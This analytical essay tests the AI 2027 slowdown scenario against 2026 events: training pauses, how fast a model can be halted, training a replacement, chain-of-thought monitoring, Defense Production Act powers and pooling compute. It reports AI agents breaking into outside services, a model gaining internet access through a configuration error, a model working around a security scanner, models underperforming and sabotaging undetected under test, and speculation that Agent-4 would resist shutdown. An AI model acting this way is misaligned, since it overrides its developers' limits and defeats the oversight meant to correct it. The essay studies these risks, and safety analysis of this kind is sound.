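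The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 led to a much larger interruption. The agents had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, it shut down the service that runs programs for models in training. Staff restored a limited version fairly quickly and then decided, one workload at a time, what could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release.

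Restarting took much longer than stopping. On 18 August, four weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI still had to move many training runs and tests of its upcoming model, Astra, to more secure systems. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring also uses about 20% as much compute as the work it covers.

OpenAI left little hardware idle when it held back one model. On 7 August it put extra restrictions on Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. This implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenBrain could likewise move its chips from Agent-4 to other work within a week or so. Restricting one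 dangerous model therefore doesn't necessarily slow a company down much.

OpenAI paused again in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says training restarted on 1 October, although OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes a company statement that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the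 monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

| Episode | What the company did | Type of action | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI restored the previous version | Withdrawal | Rollback took about a day |
| After the Hugging Face attack, July–August 2026 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Stop | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
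| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments | Stop | Several weeks |
| Internet access incident, September 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Stop | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the planned October release | Cancelled release | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November |

Anthropic announced its measures on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

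None of these actions was a rebuild. IT Brief UK describes perhaps the closest case, in which an OpenAI model built for long tasks worked around a security scanner and said so in its reasoning. OpenAI repaired the same model rather than going back to a weaker design. It changed the model's training, began monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI's Control Room system can now halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language news report. The software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer, and permission is refused if Control Room fails. Under the August rules, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying, and then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false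 alarm before pausing the work. If all of this worked as intended, the work would stop about an hour after an alarming action.

OpenBrain's position is more awkward because Agent-4 runs much of the company, including its network security. If OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, a weaker model has to take over watching for Chinese hackers the same day. OpenAI is already partly dependent on AI agents in this way. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for each workday of human labour. One team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues whose experiments were failing. If the agents went away, OpenAI would have to relearn or restaff some of that work.

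Agent-4 might also resist being shut down. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario connected with the AI Futures Project, starts from the same discovery and calls it plausible that such a model would not "go down without a fight." A shutdown switch relies on the security of the computers it runs on, and in the slowdown ending Agent-4 has spent weeks finding security holes in them. The one-day estimate for stopping a model applies to systems like those of 2026, which have not tried to defeat this kind of shutdown.

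### Letting the outsiders in

OpenBrain "quickly vets" its outside researchers, and how fast this goes depends largely on who does the vetting. A private employer can usually finish a background check in one or two weeks. Checks could be faster for people who have already worked with the company or hold a government clearance.

A new US security clearance would take too long. In early 2025, a Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took around eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The government can grant an interim clearance after reviewing the application and some basic records, often within weeks, but an interim clearance does not give access to every category of secret information. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, and a good part of the alignment field works in London or comes from other countries. If the officials on the Oversight Committee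 decided that Agent-4 was classified, OpenBrain would probably lose many of the people it wanted, and the rest would not have full access until after October.

Companies have also been slow to agree on access when clearances were not the problem. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days later. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that the access was nowhere near an employee's, because the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack and can talk only to certain people. Mikita Balesni, who had left OpenAI, recalled that auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access while he was there.

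An emergency order from the committee could cut most of this bargaining short, and OpenBrain could just hire the researchers. I still expect lawyers would want a few days to settle confidentiality terms, especially after a front-page leak. Having a working team within two weeks of the vote seems achievable if everyone treats it as the company's own hiring decision.

The interrogation could be fairly quick. OpenBrain already has the frozen copies, and AI models answer immediately, so most of the time would go into writing questions and interpreting the answers. It is less certain that the lie detector would work well enough. OpenBrain's earlier detectors raised so many false alarms that staff ignored them, and the new one would have to convince executives who do not want to believe it.

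### Training the replacement

OpenBrain would almost certainly still have Agent-2. Even the larger Agent-3 takes up only around ten terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive, and in the scenario China has been further training a stolen copy of Agent-2. Real companies also have reasons to keep old models, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly, for as long as the company exists. A company could keep the released model but lose the version saved before post-training, which would make the best starting point, though OpenBrain can avoid that with a little foresight.

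Starting from an existing base model saves a lot of time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 model took a little under two months on 2,048 chips. It then built R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, on V3. R1's two main rounds of reinforcement learning took about 198 and 80 hours, less than 12 days in total, on a quarter as many chips. These figures leave out failed runs and the time spent preparing data and building training tasks. Leading companies have also spent far more on reinforcement learning since then.

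*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual method as training a base model on long worked examples of reasoning, then applying reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenBrain would know how to do both. It could even do a new pretraining run with its computers, since scaling up the design behind Agent-4 took about three weeks on a large part of its cluster. But a new pretraining run would use up the rest of October before post-training began.

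Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 give some reason to think that a nine-month-old base could support a model that does much more than Agent-2 did. The data track perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text it has not seen, where lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If that is right, better post-training can get a very large improvement out of an old base. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, worried that the shape of the perplexity curve might come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test data were limited.

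The more recent part of the curve is less encouraging. OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that striking abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared once the logarithm of perplexity fell below 0.8. GPT-4 was at about 0.91. Post-training might not restore the abilities lost by going back past such a threshold, however much of it a company did. OpenBrain gives up less than a year of pretraining, but AI would already have been speeding up the research during that time.

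One advantage of an older base model for OpenBrain is that a weaker model has to write out more of its reasoning, which gives people more to read. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without writing anything down.

The same study makes using Agent-4 as a helper look like a worse idea. OpenAI found that training on text produced by other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. If Agent-4 wrote the worked examples for Safer-1, it could pass on that skill unintentionally, and in the scenario it has good reason to do so deliberately. OpenBrain would have to check whatever Agent-4 contributed, which would use up some of the time saved. Agent-3 is slower but seems the better assistant, because OpenBrain has no evidence that it is working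 against the company.

### Whether readable reasoning would be enough

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) makes the case for reading AI models' reasoning, which it calls a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Its contributors came from government, universities and rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Daniel Kokotajlo was among them. Monitorability is a more modest aim than faithfulness. Reasoning is monitorable if someone reading it can tell that a model is, for example, cheating, even if the text leaves out other things that influenced the model.

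This works best on hard problems, because a model has to write down intermediate steps for problems it cannot solve internally. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that new training rewards or new designs could remove this advantage. It proposes measuring whether a reader can follow the text (legibility) and whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer (coverage).

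OpenAI tested how well monitors do in practice. The score in *Monitoring Monitorability* is a product of two rates:

monitorability = share of bad cases caught × share of harmless cases cleared

A monitor that correctly classifies 90% of bad cases and 90% of harmless ones scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero, because it catches every bad case but clears no harmless ones. OpenAI said in the accompanying article, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers.

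In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models were poor at changing how they reasoned when told to, which suggested that they would also be poor at hiding things in their reasoning. Six months later, Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at controlling its reasoning 16.1% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% of the time, which removed most of that reassurance.

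When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, that the model's monitorability had decreased and that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get away with sabotage. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was "deeply worried" by the trend. Pachocki had also co-written the July 2025 paper, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* noted.

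The testers had instructed Astra to hide things, so these results do not show that it does so on its own initiative. In OpenAI's other tests, it respected safety limits better than Sol did. Control over the text may also matter less than it seems, since according to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors in some of the tests in OpenAI's November study. But OpenAI concluded in that study that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. Zvi reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, so OpenAI did not reverse the trend with its next release.

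Astra's design may be part of the reason. Forkast reported that it uses "recurrent depth", which generally means running information through the same layers of a model several times before producing the next word. This lets the model do more thinking between words, where nobody can read it. Recurrent depth is a smaller step than neuralese, which also replaces the written notes a model keeps as it works. Still, if OpenAI wanted to remove recurrent depth, it would face a problem like OpenBrain's in October and would probably have to accept a less capable model.

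Readable reasoning also takes more computing power to run. OpenAI's earlier work found that a smaller model writing a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one writing a short chain, Inc. Russia reported. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to reach the same result. This gives a company serving millions of users a reason to choose the larger model. OpenBrain could more easily spare the computing power to run the smaller one inside its own laboratory, especially after it takes over its rivals' compute in November.

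The rule against rewarding nice-looking thoughts is simple, but a large company can break it by accident. OpenAI tries to keep the programs that grade its models from seeing the models' reasoning, but it discovered that some had seen it during reinforcement learning. The company investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly reassuring, though some concern remained. OpenBrain would be setting up its new training in a hurry, when this sort of mistake seems most likely.

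I am more doubtful about the paraphrasers. They are meant to stop steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary-looking text, and OpenAI has seen no evidence of that in Astra. Astra's known weakness is that it can leave things out, and paraphrasing cannot restore what is missing. To trust Safer-1, OpenBrain would need to know how much harm the model could do without writing anything down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists tests of this among the things developers still need. It also suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. If that worked on neuralese, OpenBrain might not need to rebuild anything, though it would have to trust the translator.

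### When Safer-1 would be ready

Suppose OpenBrain starts training as soon as the committee votes, with Agent-2's base and a tested method ready. Reinforcement learning might take two or three weeks. Adapting nine months of training tasks to a model without neuralese could take another two weeks, and one failed run would add about two more. The first version of Safer-1 would then be ready about six or seven weeks after the vote, or in late November if the committee votes in early October. AI assistance could shorten training more than any other part, so I would not rule out the scenario's date for a rough first version.

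Checking the model would take longer. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, has a team of six spending four months assessing four related claims at OpenAI. One is that OpenAI's monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion, and OpenBrain needs the same assurance about Safer-1. OpenBrain could put several dozen researchers on this question alone, but six weeks would still be fast, and they could do only part of the work before the model was finished. A well-checked Safer-1 therefore seems more likely to be ready in January than in October.

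OpenBrain could start using Safer-1 before the checks were complete, and with DeepCent so close, it probably would. It could instead wait and keep working with Agent-3, which is about as fast. OpenBrain would then lose little of its lead over DeepCent, but it would depend for those extra months on a model whose thoughts nobody can read.

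## The legal power to merge rival companies' computing resources

OpenBrain needs more compute to keep up with DeepCent while using the weaker Safer-1, and in November 2027 the President gets it from OpenBrain's American rivals. If all five rivals are willing, he could probably get signed agreements within the month. If one refuses, the Defense Production Act gives him much less power than AI 2027 implies, because Congress let the Act's power to take property lapse in 1953.

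### What the President wants from the five companies

In August 2027 the White House plans to use the Act to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. By November the plan has become a milder bargain, in which the President closes the top five trailing companies' projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain.

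The bargain works only if the trailing companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue. In AI 2027, the leaders join OpenBrain along with much of their staff. But earlier, in July, their companies push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, and they think less of its safety record than OpenBrain does.

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that all the AI compute in use at the end of 2026 cost $1 trillion, with OpenBrain's part costing $200 billion. At those prices, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50% would mean buying about $300 billion of equipment, or an average of $60 billion per company. The total would probably be higher after another year of building.

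### What each part of the Act allows

The Act of 1950 had seven parts, called titles. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending, notes that Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII in 1953. Title II, which expired, had let the President requisition property for public use. He had to show an immediate need, exhaust fair offers to the owner and pay just compensation.

Title I lets the government put its own orders first. A company that receives a "rated" order must normally accept it and fill it before its other customers' orders. The highest rating, DX, outranks all others, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give it to OpenBrain's late-2026 defence contract. Contractors pass their rating on to their suppliers, so OpenBrain could send DX-rated orders for computing to the big cloud companies and be served first. The companies would have ten working days to accept or reject the orders.

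A supplier can refuse a rated order if it doesn't sell the product or if the buyer won't meet its usual prices. An AI laboratory that uses all its own chips could refuse on the ground that it doesn't sell computing. The buyer also can't pay only a nominal amount for a rated order unless the supplier agrees.

Title I also gives the President a vaguer power to allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks national defence requires. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

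Title III lets the government support production with loans, purchases and other financial help. Title VII includes voluntary agreements, which let competitors work together under government supervision and give them a defence against suits under antitrust (competition) law. The table compares these powers with what the merger needs.

| What the merger needs | Closest power | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
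| First call on rivals' computing services | Priority orders, Title I | Probably, at normal prices, from companies that already sell them |
| Control over how rivals' data centres are used | Allocation, Title I | Arguable, and a company could fight it in court |
| Money to buy the chips | Purchases and loans, Title III | The power may fit, but the funds are far too small |
| Joint work without antitrust liability | Voluntary agreements, Title VII | Yes, if the companies consent and officials complete the procedure |
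| Ownership of the chips | Requisition, Title II | No, since 1953 |
| An order to close an AGI project | None | Allocating away all its compute might have the same effect |
| Moving staff and leaders into OpenBrain | None | Priority orders cannot cover employment contracts |

The Act has worked quickly for narrower purposes. On 27 March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to use it to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. The company, which had already begun preparing to make them, had a $489 million contract 12 days later. In January 2001 President Clinton used the Act to make gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility close to bankruptcy. That is a useful precedent for OpenBrain because the direct beneficiary was a private company, but the suppliers were selling their usual product and kept their pipelines.

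### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have lasted months at a time. Those provisions lapsed in October 2025. A law passed that November extended them to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The 2026 update of that report describes a further extension to 30 September 2026.

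The Act seems to have stayed in force past that date too. On 22 October 2026 Trump used it to support oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Congress had presumably extended it again, perhaps in the stopgap funding law, which runs only to 11 December according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Congress also used a stopgap funding law for the November 2025 extension.

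Some 2026 proposals would renew the Act for longer. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes H.R. 7688, a bill that would extend the Act by five years and change many of its provisions. Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed a plain extension to September 2031. Another amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), would let the President control a material's general distribution in the civilian market for one year, plus up to 180 days if he reported to Congress that defence required it. Even that limit would leave enough time for the slowdown ending, in which a significant minority of the chips are replaced within a year of the merger.

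A lapse of the Defense Production Act in the autumn of 2027 would complicate the merger but not prevent it. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but existing rated contracts continue. OpenBrain's contract would keep its DX rating. Voluntary agreements and the Act's protection for people who obey orders don't expire with the rest of the Act. But the President would lose the allocation power, and Congress can be slow to restore it. The lapse that began in October 1990 lasted until August 1991, through all the fighting of the Gulf War.

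### If all five companies agree

A chief executive can promise that the company won't sue, but the company's shareholders, lenders and customers have made no such promise.

The shareholders would have a strong case, because directors have a duty to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In AI 2027, the leaders give up assets worth tens of billions of dollars for a token payment and personally receive seats in the body that will control superintelligence.

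The Act protects people from damages for acts that result from obeying an order under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection may be the best reason for the President to use the Act even when everyone agrees. Willing executives would probably insist on an order. Judges might still question whether the protection covers executives who helped write the order they obeyed.

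OpenBrain could also pay a fair price for the compute in shares. AI 2027 values the company at $10 trillion in February 2028, so $300 billion of compute would cost about 3% of its shares. That would remove the main complaint of the rivals' shareholders, although accountants would need a few weeks to value the equipment. Federal money is less promising. The Straits Times mentions a 2025 law that provided $1 billion under the Act for energy projects, about 0.3% of the compute's price.

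Some companies would also need a shareholder vote. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, selling "all or substantially all" of a company's assets requires approval from holders of a majority of its voting shares and at least 20 days' notice of the meeting. A private laboratory with a few large investors might get their written consent in a day instead of holding a meeting. A large company with profitable businesses outside AI might not need a vote, because its AI chips would be only part of its assets.

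Antitrust law causes more trouble. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, and OpenBrain would be buying its rivals' main equipment while they closed their competing projects. Large deals normally require notice to the federal antitrust agencies and a 30-day wait, which would use up all of November. The agencies can end the wait early, and transfers to or from a federal agency are exempt from it, so the government might buy the chips and resell them. But this removes only the waiting period, and state attorneys general and other companies could still sue.

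A voluntary agreement would provide a defence, but setting one up is slow. In June 2026 Trump opened the way for munitions makers to cooperate under this part of the Act. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, the Pentagon official in charge had been working on an agreement since about September 2025. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* also puts the preparation at nine months. The government moved faster in the COVID-19 pandemic, when its agreement with medical suppliers took effect on 17 August 2020, about five months after the national emergency began. White House staff start planning the merger in August 2027, so an agreement by November would have to be set up about two months faster than the pandemic one.

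The quickest legal arrangement is probably a lease. AI companies already rent much of their compute, and OpenBrain shares its 20% with a large cloud provider. If the five companies rented their data centres to OpenBrain, they would keep ownership, and lawyers could settle a permanent sale later. Lenders and landlords might still have to approve the new tenant. Customers who lost their computing service could sue for breach of contract, but a government order would weaken their claims. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer whose steel supplier could not deliver because the government had requisitioned the supplier's output.

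### If a company refuses

The leading case on presidential seizures began on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills just before a strike. The companies sued at once. A judge refused to block the seizure on 9 April, but another ruled against it on 29 April, and an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had lacked the power to seize the mills.

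Truman had not used the Defense Production Act's requisition power, which was still in force. The government's lawyers called its seizure procedure "much too cumbersome". Truman relied instead on his general authority as President, and the Court found that neither the Constitution nor any law authorized the seizure. A President in 2027 would have even less legal authority to draw on, because the requisition power no longer exists.

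Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion is now the usual framework for analysing such disputes. In his view, a President has the most power when acting with Congress's approval, the least when acting against its will, and an uncertain amount when Congress has been silent. Government lawyers would therefore argue that Congress approved the merger in advance through Title I.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government may be able to centralise AGI development by compelling companies to accept contracts and by controlling how materials are distributed. The wording of Title I gives this some support, because "facilities" includes buildings and services connected with their use, which could cover a data centre. Presidents have also stretched the Act for decades. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow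 complains that both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. That history makes it easier to believe that a President would try to use it this way.

The contrary argument seems stronger where the government wants the machines themselves. If allocation already allowed the President to hand one company's data centres to another, Congress would have had little reason to write a separate requisition title with its own safeguards, and letting that title expire would have changed nothing. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, objected even when President Biden used the Act in 2023 to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models, a much milder step than closing five AGI projects. It argued that the Act deals with tangible problems of supply and production and does not give the President power to regulate AI.

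Judges have recently been wary of finding large powers in general wording. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency law allowing the President to "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. The first tariffs he imposed under that law had by then been in force for about a year, which shows how slowly courts can act.

A judge can stop a seizure that Congress hasn't authorised, but courts rarely block an authorised one merely because the government hasn't paid yet. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the market value, when it takes private property for public use. If Congress has authorised the taking, the owner can normally claim that money afterwards. The Treasury could therefore face a $60 billion judgment years later, after the merger had served its purpose.

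If the President seized a company's compute unlawfully and lost in court after 55 days, as Truman did, OpenBrain could keep what it had learned in the meantime. With Safer-1's multiplier of 20, it would make about three years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in those 55 days, and no court could undo that. A judge who understood this would have a good reason to block the seizure on the first day. The government would answer that the country could lose its lead over China in the same 55 days.

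### How quickly governments have taken over companies

Earlier takeovers show that the final step can be very quick when the legal power already exists. The table again gives the time from an early warning and from the order or law that led directly to control.

| Takeover | Legal basis | Early warning | Warning to control | Order to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 28 December 1917 | A 1916 law on wartime transport | April 1917: railways begin coordinating for the war | 8 months | 2 days |
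| Steel mills, 8 April 1952 | None, as the Supreme Court later held | December 1951: Truman refers the wage dispute to a federal board | 3½ months | Same day |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, September 2008 | A law signed on 30 July 2008 | November 2007: both report large losses | 10 months | 39 days from the law |
| AIG, 16 September 2008 | Emergency lending power of the Federal Reserve, the central bank | February 2008: auditors find a serious weakness in its accounts | 7 months | Same day for the agreement |
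| TikTok's US business, 22 January 2026 | A law signed on 24 April 2024 | August 2020: Trump orders action against TikTok | 5 years and 5 months | 21 months from the law |

The railways are the best precedent for running an industry as one system. President Wilson signed the takeover proclamation on 26 December 1917, and the government took control two days later. It could move so fast partly because it left most of the existing managers in place. Congress did not settle the compensation until 21 March 1918, when it guaranteed the companies their average earnings from the three years to June 1917. But the country was at war, the 1916 law plainly covered railways, and nobody had to close a competing project or combine the railways' equipment under one private owner.

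In 2008 the government's bargaining position was unusually good because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which financed much of the US mortgage market, and AIG, a huge insurer, were close to failure. Their boards agreed to government control within days because the alternatives were worse. AIG accepted an $85 billion loan and gave the government nearly 80% of the company. The five trailing AI companies would probably be financially healthy, so their boards could wait for a better offer.

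AIG's largest shareholder sued anyway. In 2015 a court found that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its legal authority in taking the shares, but awarded no damages, and in 2017 an appeals court threw out the claim. The case supports the scenario in one respect, because the takeover could happen in a day while the lawsuit took years. It also shows that a dispute can end up in court even when the board consents.

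The TikTok sale is the least favorable precedent for the scenario's schedule. Trump tried to force a sale in 2020 and lost early rounds in court. Congress then required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell by 19 January 2025 or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, but Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while buyers, ByteDance and the Chinese government negotiated. Unlike that sale, the merger in AI 2027 would not need a foreign government's approval, but it would involve more companies and more expensive assets, and there would be no law written for the purpose.

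### Would the companies cooperate?

The early-2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the closest real test of that assumption. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. ExoBrain's *The Pentagon goes to war with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon gave Anthropic until the close of business on 27 February to accept unrestricted military use. If Anthropic didn't accept, the Pentagon might label it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act.

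Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the demand. In his public letter, he called the two threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its model as essential to national security. The Pentagon applied the label but did not use the Act, so no court decided whether the Act could force an AI company to change its terms.

The lawsuits over the label produced opposite early results. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. A Washington appeals court left in force a parallel designation made under a different law. A company fighting the merger could likewise win in one court and lose in another while its data centres stayed in dispute.

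Other companies have been more accommodating. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* noted reports that officials had discussed government stakes in major AI companies, and that Sam Altman had floated the idea of OpenAI giving up shares voluntarily. Since the dispute, the White House has reportedly made informal requests even of Anthropic, asking it not to widen access to its Mythos model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The article also mentioned some Google employees' anger over a Pentagon deal and the opening of Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI. Both suggest that a merger would be difficult, since it needs rival leaders to serve on the same committee and their staff to follow them.

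The scenario needs five such agreements in the same month. If each company had an 80% chance of agreeing and decided independently, all five would agree about a third of the time. At 90% each, all five would agree 59% of the time. A frightened public and a determined President would push all the companies toward agreeing, so their decisions would not really be independent. But each leader would also have a reason to hold out, knowing that the last company to sign could ask for the most.

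The President might therefore do better to go ahead without a company that holds out. If the five companies have equal amounts of compute, adding four of them would raise OpenBrain's share to 44% instead of 50%, still more than four times DeepCent's 10%. OpenBrain would then have nearly as much compute as in AI 2027, but one American AGI project would keep running outside the Oversight Committee's control.

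### How long the legal work would take

With five willing companies and the White House's August plan to work from, lawyers could plausibly finish short leases and a presidential order in two to four weeks. The permanent sale would take about three to six months because of the antitrust procedure, the lenders and any shareholder votes. OpenBrain could therefore realistically get the right to use the machines in November, but their ownership would probably take longer to settle.

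The President could sign an order in a day, but if the company fought it, a court might block it almost as quickly. If judges let the order stand while they considered the case, a final ruling could take two months, as in 1952, or about a year, as with the tariffs. Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing a new requisition law in advance, but in the autumn of 2026 it was still renewing the existing Act a few months at a time.

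## Moving computing power to one company and securing it

If the President has a valid order and all five trailing companies obey it, OpenBrain could get access to most of their machines in November 2027. But it would probably be using only about a quarter of them after 30 days and nearly three-quarters after 90. Bringing every site up to the security that AI 2027 describes by December would take much longer.

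### Who owns the compute and who uses it

AI chips differ in power, so analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The table uses estimates from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the world's working AI compute |
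|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% |

The shares are based on a world total of 16 million, the main estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That estimate assumes three months pass between the sale of a chip and its first use. If the delay were six months, the total in use would be about 12 million, and the five developers would have about half of it.

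At the end of 2025, no company had 20% of the world's AI computing power, the share OpenBrain has before the consolidation in AI 2027. If OpenBrain started at 20%, taking everything used by the four developers below OpenAI would bring it to 47%, close to the scenario's 50%. But in AI 2027 the trailing companies sell only "most" of their computing power. If they sold 80%, OpenBrain would reach 42% and would need the remaining 8 percentage points from a fifth company or from machines that do other work, such as choosing advertisements.

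Moving computing power to one company may be easier by late 2027, because the leading developers' share of the world's computing power is growing. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the largest two or three will each have 15–20% of a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents by then.

Fewer companies own the chips than use them. According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, and Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

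Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, so OpenBrain would mostly be taking over Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google. Google, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX own most of the machines OpenBrain would want. Having so few owners simplifies the bargaining, but engineers would still have to prepare each site.

### What has to happen at the sites

The times below are rough estimates for willing companies. Several tasks can run at once.

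| Task | Likely time | What takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| Take stock of sites and chips | Days for a list, weeks to check it | Inspecting sites |
| End or move existing work | A day for research, two to six months for customers | Finding customers another supplier |
| Transfer operating control | One or two weeks | Replacing passwords, keys and monitoring |
| Adapt the software | Days on familiar chips, one to three months on others | Finding subtle errors |
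| Link the sites | Hours to copy a model, months for fast dedicated links | Getting enough fibre-optic cable |
| Vet staff | One or two weeks for private checks, months for clearances | Government investigations |
| Harden security | Weeks for basic measures, a year or more for the highest levels | Rebuilding and inspection |

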